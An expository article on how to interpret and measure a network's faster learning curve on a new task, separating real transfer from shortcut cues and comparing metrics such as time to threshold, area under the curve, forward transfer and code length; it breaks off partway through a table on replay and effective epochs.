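# Transfer or shortcut: what the speed of a learning curve on a new task can show

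## What is inferred when one network learns a new task faster than another?

A neural network that has already learned some tasks often learns a new one faster than a network trained from scratch. Machine learning researchers commonly infer from the extra speed that the network reused something useful from its earlier tasks. That inference is sometimes right, but a network can also learn fast because an accidental pattern in the training data predicts the labels, and the two cases can look alike on a plot of accuracy against training. The difference matters when people use the network, because the pattern may not hold outside the training data.

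Gu and Shi (2025) provide an example in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*. They trained copies of ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100, a public collection of small photographs in broad categories such as fish, flowers and household furniture. Some copies learned eight categories and then four new ones, while another learned only the four new ones. In their plot, every previously trained copy that reached 60% accuracy did so sooner than the copy without earlier training.

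They had also added a small magenta square to the top-left corner of every image from two of the four new categories, and the 60% refers to those two categories. A network could improve on them by learning what the objects look like, but it could also make some of that improvement by learning about the square.

### Weights, epochs and learning curves

A network of this kind is a long calculation that takes in the colour values of an image and puts out one score per category. The category with the highest score is its answer. The calculation contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, the weights are random, so the answers are no better than guesses.

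Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step, the program runs a batch of labelled images through the network and calculates the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the scores are. It then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves each weight a little that way. An epoch is one pass through all the training images. Test accuracy is the share of right answers on images that were not used to adjust the weights.

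A learning curve plots a network's performance on a task against the amount of training on that task. A network's time to threshold is the amount of training it needs to first reach a performance level fixed in advance, such as Gu and Shi's 60%.

Pretraining is the training done before the task of interest. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on the new task. Continual learning is the study of training networks on a sequence of tasks while maintaining their performance on earlier ones. Many of its methods mix old examples into the new training, so Gu and Shi measure progress in "effective epochs", which count only the new task's examples. In all these settings, the usual comparison is the scratch baseline, which is the same network trained only on the new task from random initial weights.

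### Transfer, core features and shortcut cues

Transfer is a change in learning or performance on a new task caused by earlier training on other tasks. The change can be for the worse, which Taylor and Stone (2009) call negative transfer in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, a survey of programs that learn by trial and reward.

On this definition, a previously trained network that reliably beats its scratch baseline shows transfer, whatever the reason, provided that the two differ only in their training history. The definition doesn't specify what the earlier training put into the weights, or whether it is useful outside the training data. People who say that a fast curve "shows transfer" usually mean that the network retained knowledge that belongs to the new task, which is a stronger claim and the one in dispute.

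A core feature, such as the outline of a fish, is a property of the input that belongs to the task and still predicts the label in deployment, when the network runs on real inputs. A shortcut cue is a property that predicts the label in the training data but not in deployment. The magenta square is a shortcut cue, since fish outside the experiment presumably do not come with one.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, make the distinction formal. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part (the cue) and consider someone who already knows the core part. Does the cue tell that person anything more about the label *y*? In the training data it does:

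P_train(*y* | core, cue) ≠ P_train(*y* | core)

In deployment it does not:

P_deploy(*y* | core, cue) = P_deploy(*y* | core)

Suppose the photographs are blurred, so that a careful viewer who goes by shape names the correct category 80% of the time. In training, each category also has its own coloured square, and a viewer who also uses the squares gets everything right. In deployment the colours are random, so a viewer who has come to rely on them does much worse than 80%.

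If the core part fully determines the label, no cue can add information, so nothing counts as spurious under the definition's formula. A network may still rely on the cue, because a patch of flat colour is easier to extract from pixels than the shape of an animal. Sharp photographs of fish come close to this case. The looser definition, a cue that predicts the label in training but fails to in deployment, covers this case, so it is better for judging learning curves.

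Tanaka and colleagues' results show how much a cue can inflate a model's score. They trained models to predict, from measurements of a mathematical problem, how likely one search algorithm was to beat another on it. Both algorithms consider only which of two candidate solutions is better, not by how much. Stretching the scale of the values unevenly while keeping their order therefore doesn't affect how the algorithms behave, but it does change many of the measurements. A model trained on all the measurements had an R² of 0.85 on ordinary test problems, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On stretched versions of the same problems, its R² was 0.23. A model restricted to measurements that stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 on both. These are final scores, not learning speeds, but the same mistake is possible with either. Someone who compared the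 models only on the ordinary problems would have chosen the one whose score fell on the stretched problems.

### Four explanations of a faster curve

A cue in the new task is available to both networks and may well speed up both. Finding one is therefore not enough to explain why the previously trained network learns faster. The cue must also help that network more than the other.

When one network learns a new task faster than another, the usual explanation is that it has reusable features. A network that has learned to sort eight categories has had to respond to edges, textures and outlines, which new categories also have. The new training therefore mostly has to connect existing detectors to new labels. Gu and Shi designed their first phase, which has no magenta squares, to produce features of roughly this kind.

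The gap may instead come from a shortcut cue. If the earlier tasks contained the same cue, the network already responds to it when the new task begins. Even if they did not, earlier training may have made the network sensitive to bright patches of colour, so that it learns to respond to the square in fewer steps than a network with random weights would. Gu and Shi point out that spurious cues can speed up learning by supplying an easy signal, but can also impair it by weakening the gradients for more informative features.

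A network can have a head start without either kind of feature, because earlier training also changes how large the weights are and how they are spread. A training step of a given size may make better progress from some starting weights than from others, even if nothing the network has learned to detect is useful in the new task.

Finally, the faster network may have already learned some or all of the task. If its earlier training included the same images, or the same categories under other names, it already has the answers or the skill, and fine-tuning only has to bring them out. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied memory in the 1880s by learning lists of nonsense syllables, found that he could relearn an old list in fewer repetitions than he had first needed. The saving measured how much of that list he had retained and was not evidence that he had become better at learning lists. With networks,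 this possibility is hard to exclude when nobody has a full record of the earlier training data. It also differs only in degree from having reusable features, since a network may have learned only part of a skill.

Gu and Shi discuss only reusable features and cues. The table's predictions for all four explanations are deductions, not experimental results. The middle column covers test images from which the experimenter has removed the cue.

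| Source of the speed | With the cue removed | As training continues |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable features | The lead remains | The scratch baseline catches up if new examples are plentiful, and may stay behind if they are few |
| Shortcut cue | The lead shrinks, vanishes or reverses | Accuracy holds up on images with the cue and may stay poor on images without it |
| Feature-independent speed-up | The lead remains | Both networks end at about the same accuracy |
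| Answers or skills already present | The lead remains | The previously trained network gains little more, having come near its final level almost at once |

Removing the cue is therefore a good way to detect a shortcut, but it establishes little else. If one network still learns faster without the cue, the reason could be reusable features, well-scaled weights, earlier training on what is in effect the same task, or a different cue that nobody thought to remove.

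Longer training is of limited help in telling the explanations apart. If both curves end at the same height, pretraining may have sped up learning without providing useful features. But it may also have provided reusable features, if there were enough new examples for the scratch baseline to learn equally good ones. A more informative comparison would give the scratch baseline random weights with the same size and spread as the pretrained ones. If the pretrained network's lead disappears, features are not needed to explain it. More than one explanation can also be true at once, and a lead that halves when the shortcut cue is removed is perhaps the hardest result to interpret.

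### Trials to criterion and the water jars

Psychologists drew this kind of inference about people long before anyone trained a network. Taylor and Stone cite Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth, who in 1901 reported experiments in which people practised estimating the areas of rectangles and then judged other shapes. People improved less on other shapes than on shapes like the practised ones. Thorndike and Woodworth thought it likely that practice on one task helps with another only where the two have identical elements, which is recognisably the idea of reusable features. For instance, a person can use the same remembered standard area to judge a triangle as well as a rectangle.

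However, they measured errors before and after practice, not the speed of learning. They recognized that practicing one task might not make a person any better at another, but could still help them improve at it faster.

Later psychologists measured that directly by counting trials to criterion, the number of attempts a learner needs before performance reaches a fixed standard. Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide for the US Air Force on testing flight simulators, gives a formula and cites earlier versions from 1948 and 1957. Let *C* be the average number of trials, hours or errors that students without simulator practice accumulate in the aircraft before they meet the standard, and *X* the average for students with simulator practice. Then

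percent transfer = (*C* − *X*) / *C* × 100

If the untrained group needs 10 hours and the simulator group needs 5, transfer is 50%. Payne expressly leaves aside what transfers. The figure would be the same whether the students learned to judge a landing or learned which manoeuvres their examiner likes.

In animal research, speed on new problems became evidence for a general ability. The encyclopedia article *Learning*, by Kimble, Brogden and colleagues, describes Harry Harlow's 1949 work, in which monkeys had to tell one thing from another in several hundred problems. By the end, they solved new problems after a single trial. Stored answers don't explain this well, since the problems were new, and psychologists call it "learning to learn".

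Abraham Luchins's 1942 experiments showed that practice can lead people to use a long method when a shorter one would work. He gave people three jars of known size and asked them to measure out a certain amount of water. In one problem, jar A holds 21 units, jar B 127 and jar C 3, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After five practice problems that this formula solved, Luchins set others that also had a shorter solution. With jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18, the formula works (39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18), but so does filling A and C (15 + 3 = 18). Most of the people who had practised used the long method, while nearly everyone in a comparison group without the practice used the short one.

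Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a setting or an attitude. In a later experiment, the experimenters told some subjects in advance that one elaborate formula would solve all six jar problems. Those subjects worked quickly but missed the simpler solutions, so they would have looked good if judged on speed alone.

Luchins also included a problem on which the practised formula fails. The jars hold 28, 76 and 3, and the target is 25. The formula gives 42, while 28 − 3 gives the answer. He tested ninety-eight schoolchildren under time pressure, and three solved it. An experimenter who removes a suspected cue from an image hopes to create the same situation, in which the habit no longer gives the right answer.

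Gu and Shi took the name for their Einstellung Rigidity Index, which combines learning speed with final accuracy and reliance on a suspected cue. The analogy is imperfect because Luchins's subjects learned their formula from the practice problems, whereas the magenta square in Gu and Shi's experiment appears only in the new task. The earlier training therefore cannot have taught the network to use the square, and can at most have made it easier to pick up.

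## How is learning speed turned into a number?

A learning curve is a series of measurements. To state how much faster one network learned than another, a researcher has to reduce two curves to one number, and the usual methods can give different answers about which network was faster.

An invented example illustrates the disagreements. Two networks learn to sort photographs into four equally common categories, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25. One has had earlier training, and the other is the scratch baseline. The experimenter tests both before training on this task and after each of five epochs.

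| Epoch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Scratch baseline | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The pretrained network starts well ahead but improves slowly, and the scratch baseline overtakes it between epochs 3 and 4.

### Five measures of transfer

Taylor and Stone describe five measures of transfer for programs that earn rewards, but accuracy can replace reward. In the table below, *P*(*t*) and *S*(*t*) are the accuracies of the pretrained network and the scratch baseline after *t* epochs. The area under a curve is the accuracy added up over all of training, with straight lines joining the test results.

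| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Jumpstart | *P*(0) − *S*(0) | 0.25 |
| Asymptotic performance | final *P* − final *S* | −0.05, if epoch 5 counts as final |
| Total reward | area under *P* − area under *S* | 3.25 − 2.82 = 0.43 |
| Transfer ratio | (area under *P* − area under *S*) / area under *S* | 0.15 |
| Time to threshold | first *t* at which the network reaches the threshold | at 0.60: 1 epoch for *P*, 3 for *S* |

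The adaptation delay is the pretrained network's time to threshold minus that of the network trained from scratch. A negative value means that the pretrained network was faster. At a threshold of 0.60, the delay is −2 epochs.

Taylor and Stone name a drawback for each measure. Jumpstart measures only how well a network performs before it learns anything about the new task, so it does not strictly measure learning speed. It also depends on how the experimenter sets up the network. If new categories require a new output layer with random weights, the network starts near chance whatever it learned earlier.

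Asymptotic performance is hard to measure because it is hard to tell when learning has finished. The scratch baseline in the example gained three points in its last epoch and may well improve further. Waiting for both curves to level off can take impractically long. Two networks can also reach the same final accuracy after very different amounts of training, and asymptotic performance doesn't capture that difference.

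Total reward combines the head start, the rate of improvement and the final level, but it depends on when training stops. If both networks in the example stayed at their epoch 5 accuracies, the gap between their totals would shrink by 0.05 per epoch, and the scratch baseline would have the larger total after about nine more epochs. Taylor and Stone therefore recommend total reward for tasks with a well-defined duration.

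The transfer ratio has the same weakness. It would be 0.34 if training had stopped after epoch 3, and 0.03 if training had continued for five more epochs without improvement. It also changes when someone adds a constant to all the scores. For accuracy, the natural constant to subtract is 0.25, the score a network gets by guessing. Subtracting it from every point reduces the areas to 2.00 and 1.57 and raises the ratio from 0.15 to 0.27, even though the two curves are otherwise the same.

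Measuring time to threshold requires choosing a threshold, which may be arbitrary. Taylor and Stone think none of the five measures is enough on its own to describe the benefits of transfer, and they suggest reporting several. They also warn against using any of them to compare results from different domains.

### Equal training and equal performance

There are two basic ways to compare a pair of learning curves. One is to compare performance after the same amount of training, which is the vertical distance between the curves on a plot. In the example, the pretrained network is 11 points ahead after two epochs. The other is to compare the amount of training needed to reach the same performance, which is the horizontal distance. Jumpstart, asymptotic performance and the area measures use vertical distances, and time to threshold uses horizontal ones.

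The two distances needn't be similar in size. A large gap in accuracy may amount to a fraction of an epoch where the curves are steep, while a gap of one point may take many epochs to close where they are nearly flat.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, draw the same distinction for curves that plot a network's loss against the number of examples it learned from. They argue that fixing the number of examples measures a property of a dataset of that size, while fixing the loss measures a property of a predictor of a specified quality. Two researchers, one with a small dataset and one with a large dataset, may therefore prefer different networks without either being wrong.

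Crossing curves are common in practice. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how quickly different training algorithms get networks to a target. It compares algorithms rather than training histories, but using it also requires turning curves into numbers. As an illustration, they trained ResNet-50, a larger relative of the network in Gu and Shi's experiment, twice on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The two runs ended with errors of 24.0% and 24.4%. Their curves crossed several times, even when Dahl and colleagues plotted only the best error so far. They call comparing two such curves directly "ill-posed", because the answer depends on what counts as finished.

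They fix a target close to the best result that standard methods reliably achieve, and measure how long each run takes to reach it. They reject the area under the curve because improvements that affect only the beginning of training are irrelevant in most applications. That is a good reason if the goal is a finished model, but a weaker one if the goal is to learn what earlier training left in the weights, because those effects may be clearest in the first few epochs.

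### Choosing the threshold

In the invented example, the choice of threshold determines the size of the adaptation delay and also its sign.

| Threshold | Pretrained network | Scratch baseline | Adaptation delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | epoch 0 | epoch 2 | −2 |
| 0.60 | epoch 1 | epoch 3 | −2 |
| 0.65 | epoch 2 | epoch 3 | −1 |
| 0.69 | epoch 4 | epoch 4 | 0 |
| 0.70 | epoch 5 | epoch 4 | +1 |
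| 0.75 | not by epoch 5 | epoch 5 | more than 0 |

A low threshold mostly measures the head start, and a high one mostly measures which network ends up better. Someone who chose the threshold after seeing the curves could report that earlier training helped, hurt or made no difference. Fixing the threshold in advance, as Gu and Shi did at 0.6, prevents this, but the result still holds only for that threshold. Reporting the delay over a range of thresholds is more representative but, as Taylor and Stone point out, it produces another curve instead of a single number.

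The most recent AlgoPerf results show the same effect in a large comparison. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 entries on nine tasks, including image classification, speech recognition and translation. An entry scored nothing on a task if it missed the target. One version of Muon, a recent training algorithm, came close to many of the targets without reaching them and ranked sixth. When the researchers recalculated the ranking with every target 12% easier, it came first.

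They also found that making every target 10% easier saved much more time on some tasks than on others. Their baseline algorithm then needed only about 5% of its original time on a task of predicting clicks on advertisements, but about 75% on a language task. Using one threshold for several new tasks creates a similar problem, since 60% accuracy may be trivial on one task and out of reach on another. Setting each threshold at, say, 90% of the scratch baseline's final accuracy makes the tasks more comparable, but any error in that final accuracy also shifts the threshold.

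### Checkpoints and smoothing

Researchers see a network's performance only at checkpoints, when they test it. If the experimenter in the example had tested only at epochs 0 and 5, both networks would appear to reach 0.60 at epoch 5, and the delay would be zero instead of −2. Testing at epochs 0, 2 and 4 would change the delay at 0.65 from −1 to −2. Interpolating between checkpoints gives finer values (about −1.7 epochs at 0.60), but requires assuming that accuracy rises in a straight line between them.

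When accuracy fluctuates, more frequent testing makes a network more likely to cross the threshold early by luck, because time to threshold uses the first crossing. Suppose a network's accuracy has levelled off at 0.58 and varies randomly from one test to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A single test has about a 16% chance of showing 0.60 or more, but the chance that at least one of ten independent tests does so is about 82%. Researchers therefore need to test both networks at the same moments.

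Smoothing reduces noise by replacing each point with an average of neighbouring points, but it also moves the crossings. In the example, averaging each test with the two before it moves the pretrained network's crossing of 0.60 from epoch 1 to epoch 3, and the scratch baseline's from epoch 3 to epoch 4. The pretrained network's delay relative to the baseline therefore shrinks from −2 to −1. Its crossing moves further because much of its advantage is in the first few points, which smoothing averages together.

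*Lifelong Learning Metrics* (New, Baker and colleagues, 2022), a guide written for a US defence research programme, gives one explicit recipe for smoothing scores. It averages them over a window of 20% of the training on a task or 100 learning experiences, whichever is smaller. A learning experience might be one game or one batch of images. The recipe then raises any score below the 10th percentile to that level and lowers any score above the 90th percentile to that level, which removes outliers but can also flatten a real difference at the top. The guide presents this recipe as an example rather than a requirement, so two papers can use the same measure and threshold on the same raw data and still get different delays if they smooth differently.

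### Random seeds and tuning

Two runs of the same network on the same data usually differ, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. To compare training histories, experimenters need to repeat each condition with several seeds.

The variation in time to threshold is roughly the variation in accuracy divided by the slope of the curve. The scratch baseline in the example gains ten points per epoch as it passes 0.60, so a seed that lowers its accuracy by one point delays the crossing by about a tenth of an epoch. The pretrained network gains only one point per epoch as it approaches 0.70, so the same one-point difference delays its crossing by an epoch or more. A few seeds may therefore be enough for a threshold on the steep part of both curves but far too few for one near a plateau.

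Real experiments can be at least this sensitive. Dahl and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 20 seeds for each of two settings, and the best errors ranged from 22.4% to 23.0%. One setting had a median of 22.7%. If that had been the target, the seed alone would have determined whether a run with that setting reached it.

The two settings differed in their training budgets, which were 186,666 and 233,333 steps. In both, the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, fell gradually over the whole budget. Accuracy tends to improve most near the end of such a schedule, so the longer schedule produced a slower curve. Yet the median errors were almost the same, 22.7% for the shorter budget and 22.6% for the longer. In a study of transfer, a pretrained network with a short schedule could likewise appear to learn faster than a baseline trained from scratch on a long one,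 even if the earlier training had contributed nothing.

Researchers choose the learning rate and other settings, called hyperparameters, by trying several combinations and keeping the best. Dahl and colleagues showed that the range they search can change the result even when the algorithm stays the same. They drew 100 combinations from a narrow range and 100 from a broad one that contained it, then simulated picking the best of 20 from each. For ResNet-50, the narrow range gave a median error of 23.3% and the broad range 24.3%, although both ranges had looked reasonable beforehand.

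A single missing setting can have a larger effect. In another of their experiments, a small change to a network's design nearly doubled its final error under one training algorithm, from 3.8% to 7.3%. Increasing the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps brought the error back to 3.8%. The problem was instability at the start of training, which depends on the starting weights. A baseline trained from scratch may therefore need this warm-up even when a pretrained network does not, and would appear to learn slowly without it.

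Equal treatment is also hard to define. In the 2026 AlgoPerf study, Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each of several algorithms. They scored speed as the time limit divided by the time to target, averaged over the nine tasks. With one combination for all tasks, the algorithm NAdamW scored 0.99 and Muon 0.93. With the best combination for each task, Muon scored 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51. Giving two networks identical settings and giving each its own best settings are both defensible, but can produce opposite rankings. In a study of transfer, the first approach may handicap whichever network the settings suit less. The second requires that both networks get the same number of trials and are tuned for the same goal, because the settings that give the best final accuracy often do not reach a threshold soonest.

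### Runs that never reach the threshold

Some runs use up the experiment's budget without reaching the threshold. Statisticians call these runs censored because we know only that their time to threshold is greater than the budget.

Leaving these runs out of an average makes learning look faster, because the budget removes only slow runs. Hamey (1991), in *Benchmarking Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, measured the effect on exclusive-or, a small problem in which a network must output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. He trained 10,000 networks from different random weights for up to 2,000 epochs, and 76% succeeded, in 50 epochs on average. He then used a formula fitted to the slowest successes to predict that, without the limit, 93% would eventually succeed, in 409 epochs on average. Hamey warned that the prediction may not be very reliable, since it rested on only about 1,000 runs.

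The limit can also determine which method looks better. Hamey compared standard training with a variant on the same problem. Standard training solved more trials with a limit of 3,000 epochs, but the variant solved more with a limit of 10,000.

Some researchers had used the harmonic mean of the training times because very long times barely affect it. It is the number of runs divided by the sum of 1/*t* over all the times *t*, and it came to 40 epochs on the exclusive-or problem. Hamey objected that the shortest times dominate it, so a method with erratic times gets a better score than a steady one. He proposed counting the total training per successful network, including the training spent on failed runs. On exclusive-or, the policy that needed the least training was to restart with new weights after 49 epochs without success, which took 59 epochs per success. This figure is useful to someone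 who needs one working network, but it does not give the speed of a typical run.

A smaller invented example shows how censoring can reverse a comparison of training histories. Each network has five runs and a budget of 20 epochs.

| | Epochs needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 4, 6, over 20, over 20, over 20 |
| Scratch baseline | 9, 10, 11, 13, 17 |

Averaging only the runs that finish gives 5 epochs for the pretrained network and 12 for the baseline trained from scratch. This makes the pretrained network look more than twice as fast, even though most of its runs never finished.

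Another common solution is to fill in a number for the missing times. *Run2Survive* (2020), a paper on predicting which algorithm will solve a problem soonest, mentions two usual choices, the time limit and ten times the limit. In the example, the pretrained network's average is 14 epochs with the first choice and 122 with the second. The paper calls filling in times a deliberate distortion of the data, but also considers it wasteful to discard the unfinished runs.

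Filling in the limit for each failure is the most generous assumption possible, since it treats the failure as a success that came just too late. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of the first AlgoPerf competition, used this assumption to calculate average speed-ups. One entry came third on that measure even though it had valid times on only four of the eight tasks.

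The competition's official scores used medians instead. The organisers repeated each measurement five times, treated a missed target as an infinite time, and took the middle value. An entry therefore got a finite time only if at least three of the five repetitions hit the target. On one image task, several entries hit the target at least once, but only one did so reliably. In the invented example, the median is 11 epochs for the scratch baseline and over 20 for the pretrained network, so the baseline is faster by this measure. The median requires no invented times, but it does not reflect the two runs in which the pretrained network was much faster than any scratch run.

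Survival curves keep that information. The name comes from medicine, where the curves show the share of patients still alive at each time after treatment. Here they show the share of runs still below the threshold. For the pretrained network, the share falls to 80% at epoch 4 and 60% at epoch 6, and stays there. For the scratch baseline, it stays at 100% until epoch 9 and reaches zero at epoch 17. More of the pretrained runs have reached the threshold early in training, but from epoch 11 onwards more of the scratch runs have.

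When runs stop at different times, for instance because one crashed, the standard method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. *Too much information* (2022) applies it to programs that solve logical formulas, some of which were still running when the experimenters stopped them. The estimated share of runs still below the threshold after time *t* is

*F*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ) over all finishing times *t*ᵢ up to *t*

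where *d*ᵢ is the number of runs that finish at time *t*ᵢ and *n*ᵢ is the number still under way just before it. Suppose that one of the three unfinished pretrained runs crashed at epoch 5. At epoch 4, one run in five finishes, which leaves 80%. At epoch 6, one of the remaining three finishes, and the estimate becomes 0.80 × 2/3, or 53%. The crashed run counts for as long as anyone was watching it. This works only if the crash had nothing to do with the run's progress. If an experimenter stops runs because they look hopeless, the survival curve will make the network look faster than it is.

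The mean time from a survival curve is not well defined if the longest run is censored, as *Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations* (2020) points out. Researchers can still report the median, if at least half the runs finish, or the share of runs that finish within a given budget.

Another option is to extrapolate from unfinished runs. In the 2026 AlgoPerf study of tuning, Kasimbeg and colleagues fitted a formula to each run's best results so far and projected when the run would reach the target. They gave a score of zero to any run whose projected time was more than twice the budget. This separates near misses from hopeless runs, but it assumes that the network will keep improving along the same gradually flattening curve.

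Censoring also affects the adaptation delay. If only the pretrained network misses the threshold, the delay is positive but of unknown size. If both networks miss it, even the sign is unknown, so recording a delay of zero would be wrong.

### Normalised area in continual learning

Continual learning researchers often avoid thresholds altogether and use a version of the area under the curve. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm learns a sequence of tasks such as closing a tap or pushing an object, define forward transfer on a task as

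*FT* = (*A* − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

*A* is the robot's average success rate over the whole training period on that task, and *A*₀ is the same average for a robot that learns only that task. The denominator is the largest possible improvement over the baseline. In the example with four categories of photographs, the average accuracies are 0.65 and 0.564, so forward transfer is 0.086/0.436, or about 0.20. This means the pretrained network closed about a fifth of the gap between the scratch baseline and a network with perfect accuracy from the start of training.

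Unlike the transfer ratio, this formula still gives the same result, 0.20, if accuracy is rescaled so that chance becomes 0 and perfect accuracy remains 1. It also uses every test, so no run is censored and no single noisy checkpoint matters much. But the result depends on the length of training. The same two curves give 0.29 if training stops after epoch 3, and 0.05 if both stay flat for another five epochs. Continual World therefore fixes the budget at one million steps per task.

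Forward transfer cannot exceed 1, but it can fall far below −1 when the baseline is strong. With a baseline average of 0.90, an improvement to 0.95 gives +0.5, and a drop to 0.80 gives −1. The formula divides by zero if the baseline is perfect throughout, so Wołczyk and colleagues exclude such tasks. They acknowledge that the result depends on the hyperparameters. They typically ran 20 seeds and calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the runs.

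*A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still gives an area-based comparison as the definition of forward transfer in the field's common benchmarks. New and colleagues use the name for a type of jumpstart, (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the scores on a new task after and before training on a different one. With *a* = 0.50 and *b* = 0.25, this gives 0.33. They also define sample efficiency, which multiplies the ratio of the two networks' highest levels by the ratio of the times they took to reach them. If both networks reach their highest level at epoch 5, the result is 0.93, and a value below 1 means the pretrained network did worse on this measure. The same pair of curves can thus have a forward transfer of 0.20 or 0.33, depending on the definition, and a sample efficiency that favors the network without pretraining.

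One of Wołczyk and colleagues' results shows that the area is a poor measure of what a network retained. They trained the robot on every pair of tasks, one after the other, including pairs that repeated the same task. Transfer in the repeated pairs was sometimes quite small, although one might expect it to be nearly perfect. They found that this was mainly because the learning program discarded its store of recent experience between tasks. The network started the second task with the right skill in its weights, but the rest of the training procedure held it back.

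### Counting bits and examples

The measures so far score a network's answers as right or wrong and usually plot the results against steps or epochs. Three other measures use the probabilities the network outputs and count examples instead. They suit cases where labelled data is expensive, though choosing the unit for the horizontal axis is a separate problem.

Yogatama and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, use online code length to measure how quickly language models learn new tasks. The idea comes from data compression. Alice has a list of examples with their labels, and Bob has the same examples without the labels. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Both start with identical copies of a network and agree on how to train it. For each example, the network predicts the label, Alice sends just enough information to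 identify the correct one, and both train their copies on it before moving to the next. If the network gave the correct label a probability *p*, sending it takes −log₂ *p* bits. With *K* possible labels and *n* examples, the total is

*L* = log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, network trained on examples 1 to *i* − 1), summed from *i* = 2 to *n*

With four categories, a network that guesses needs 2 bits per label. One that gives the right label a probability of 0.9 needs only 0.15 bits, while one that gives it a probability of 0.01 needs 6.6 bits. A network that learns quickly soon makes good predictions, so it needs fewer bits in total.

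Adding up a network's loss on each example gives a total close to the area under a learning curve, as Yogatama and colleagues note, with loss in place of accuracy and examples in place of epochs. This total needs no threshold, and the network is tested on each example before training on it, so memorising old examples doesn't help by itself. Confident mistakes add more to the total than hesitant ones. Researchers can also include the complexity of the model or the resources used in training. But every network has to see the examples in the same order, and the total depends on how many examples there are.

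Code length can reveal differences that don't show up in final accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports an experiment in which a small network learned to predict labels from a language model's internal representations of words. The labels were parts of speech in one task and arbitrary in a control task. At the model's lowest layer, the small network was more accurate on the control task, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but the code length was 302 kilobits for the control task and 173 for parts of speech. The network needed many more examples to learn the arbitrary labels.

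Whitney and colleagues fix the quality of the result instead of the amount of data. Their ε sample complexity is the smallest number of training examples with which a network's expected loss on new examples falls to a chosen value ε. This is time to threshold with examples as the unit, and it has the same problems when the choice of ε is arbitrary or the data runs out first. They also propose surplus description length, which adds up how far the loss exceeds ε at each dataset size:

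*SDL*(ε) = Σ max(loss after *n* examples − ε, 0), summed over *n*

Two networks may both need 1,000 examples to reach a loss of ε, but the one whose loss is just above ε for most of those examples will have the lower surplus. Unlike code length, the surplus stops growing once the loss stays below ε, so adding more data no longer changes the comparison.

None of these measures can show why a network learned faster. Code length reflects improvements in architecture, initial weights and learning algorithm, which Yogatama and colleagues count as an advantage, but a shorter code could therefore come from any of them. The measures also can't show whether a network relies on a cue. Suppose half the test images contain a cue that reveals the category. A network that gets 96% of those images right and 28% of the others has an overall accuracy of 0.62, the same as a network that gets 62% of both kinds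 right. The pretrained network in the example had this accuracy after one epoch. If the two networks' overall accuracies match at every epoch, they have the same jumpstart, area, transfer ratio and time to threshold, even though one does little better than guessing when the cue is missing.

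## What should the horizontal axis count?

Epochs are a good unit of training when both networks see only the new task's data, in batches of the same size. But many continual learning methods use replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. An epoch can then involve different amounts of new data, weight updates and computation for different methods, so a network that learns faster by one count may learn slower by another.

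Suppose a new task has 10,000 images, and a program counts every 100 updates (changes to the weights) as an epoch. With batches of 100 new images, the scratch baseline trains on the whole training set in one epoch. A network with batches of 50 new and 50 old images trains on only 5,000 of the new ones. If the program defines an epoch as one pass through the new images, the second network's epoch takes 200 updates. Both definitions are reasonable, but they produce different learning curves from the same run.

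### Effective epochs

Gu and Shi correct for replay with effective epochs, but they describe the unit inconsistently. They first define it as the number of updates that use new-task examples, divided by the size of the new task's training set. They then add that when an update mixes new and replayed examples, only the new ones count.

The first wording is off by the batch size. With 10,000 images and batches of 100, one full pass takes 100 updates, and 100/10,000 is 0.01 effective epochs instead of 1. Taken literally, Gu and Shi's budget of 50 effective epochs would then be 500,000 updates, or 5,000 passes through the data. They presumably counted examples, which gives a usable rule:

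effective epochs = new-task examples processed / new-task examples in the training set

An example counts each time the network trains on it. If every batch contains *b* new examples and the training set contains *N*, the network has completed *U* × *b* / *N* effective epochs after *U* updates.

Leaving out *b* matters because it differs between methods; if it were the same for all of them, every number would shrink equally. A network with 50 new and 50 old images per batch needs 200 updates for one pass through the new images. Under the first wording, that pass counts as 0.02 effective epochs, compared with 0.01 for the scratch baseline, so the network appears to have trained twice as long on the same new data.

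The correction affects only two of the five continual learning methods that Gu and Shi compared. DER++ replays stored images, and Deep Generative Replay trains a second network to imitate old images. The other three are ordinary fine-tuning and two methods that restrict how the weights change. These use only new images, so their effective epochs are the same as ordinary epochs.

### A worked example with replay

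The table shows what one effective epoch involves for a scratch baseline and two replay learners, all with the same 10,000 new images.

| Learner | New images per update | Old images per update | Updates per effective epoch | Images processed per effective epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
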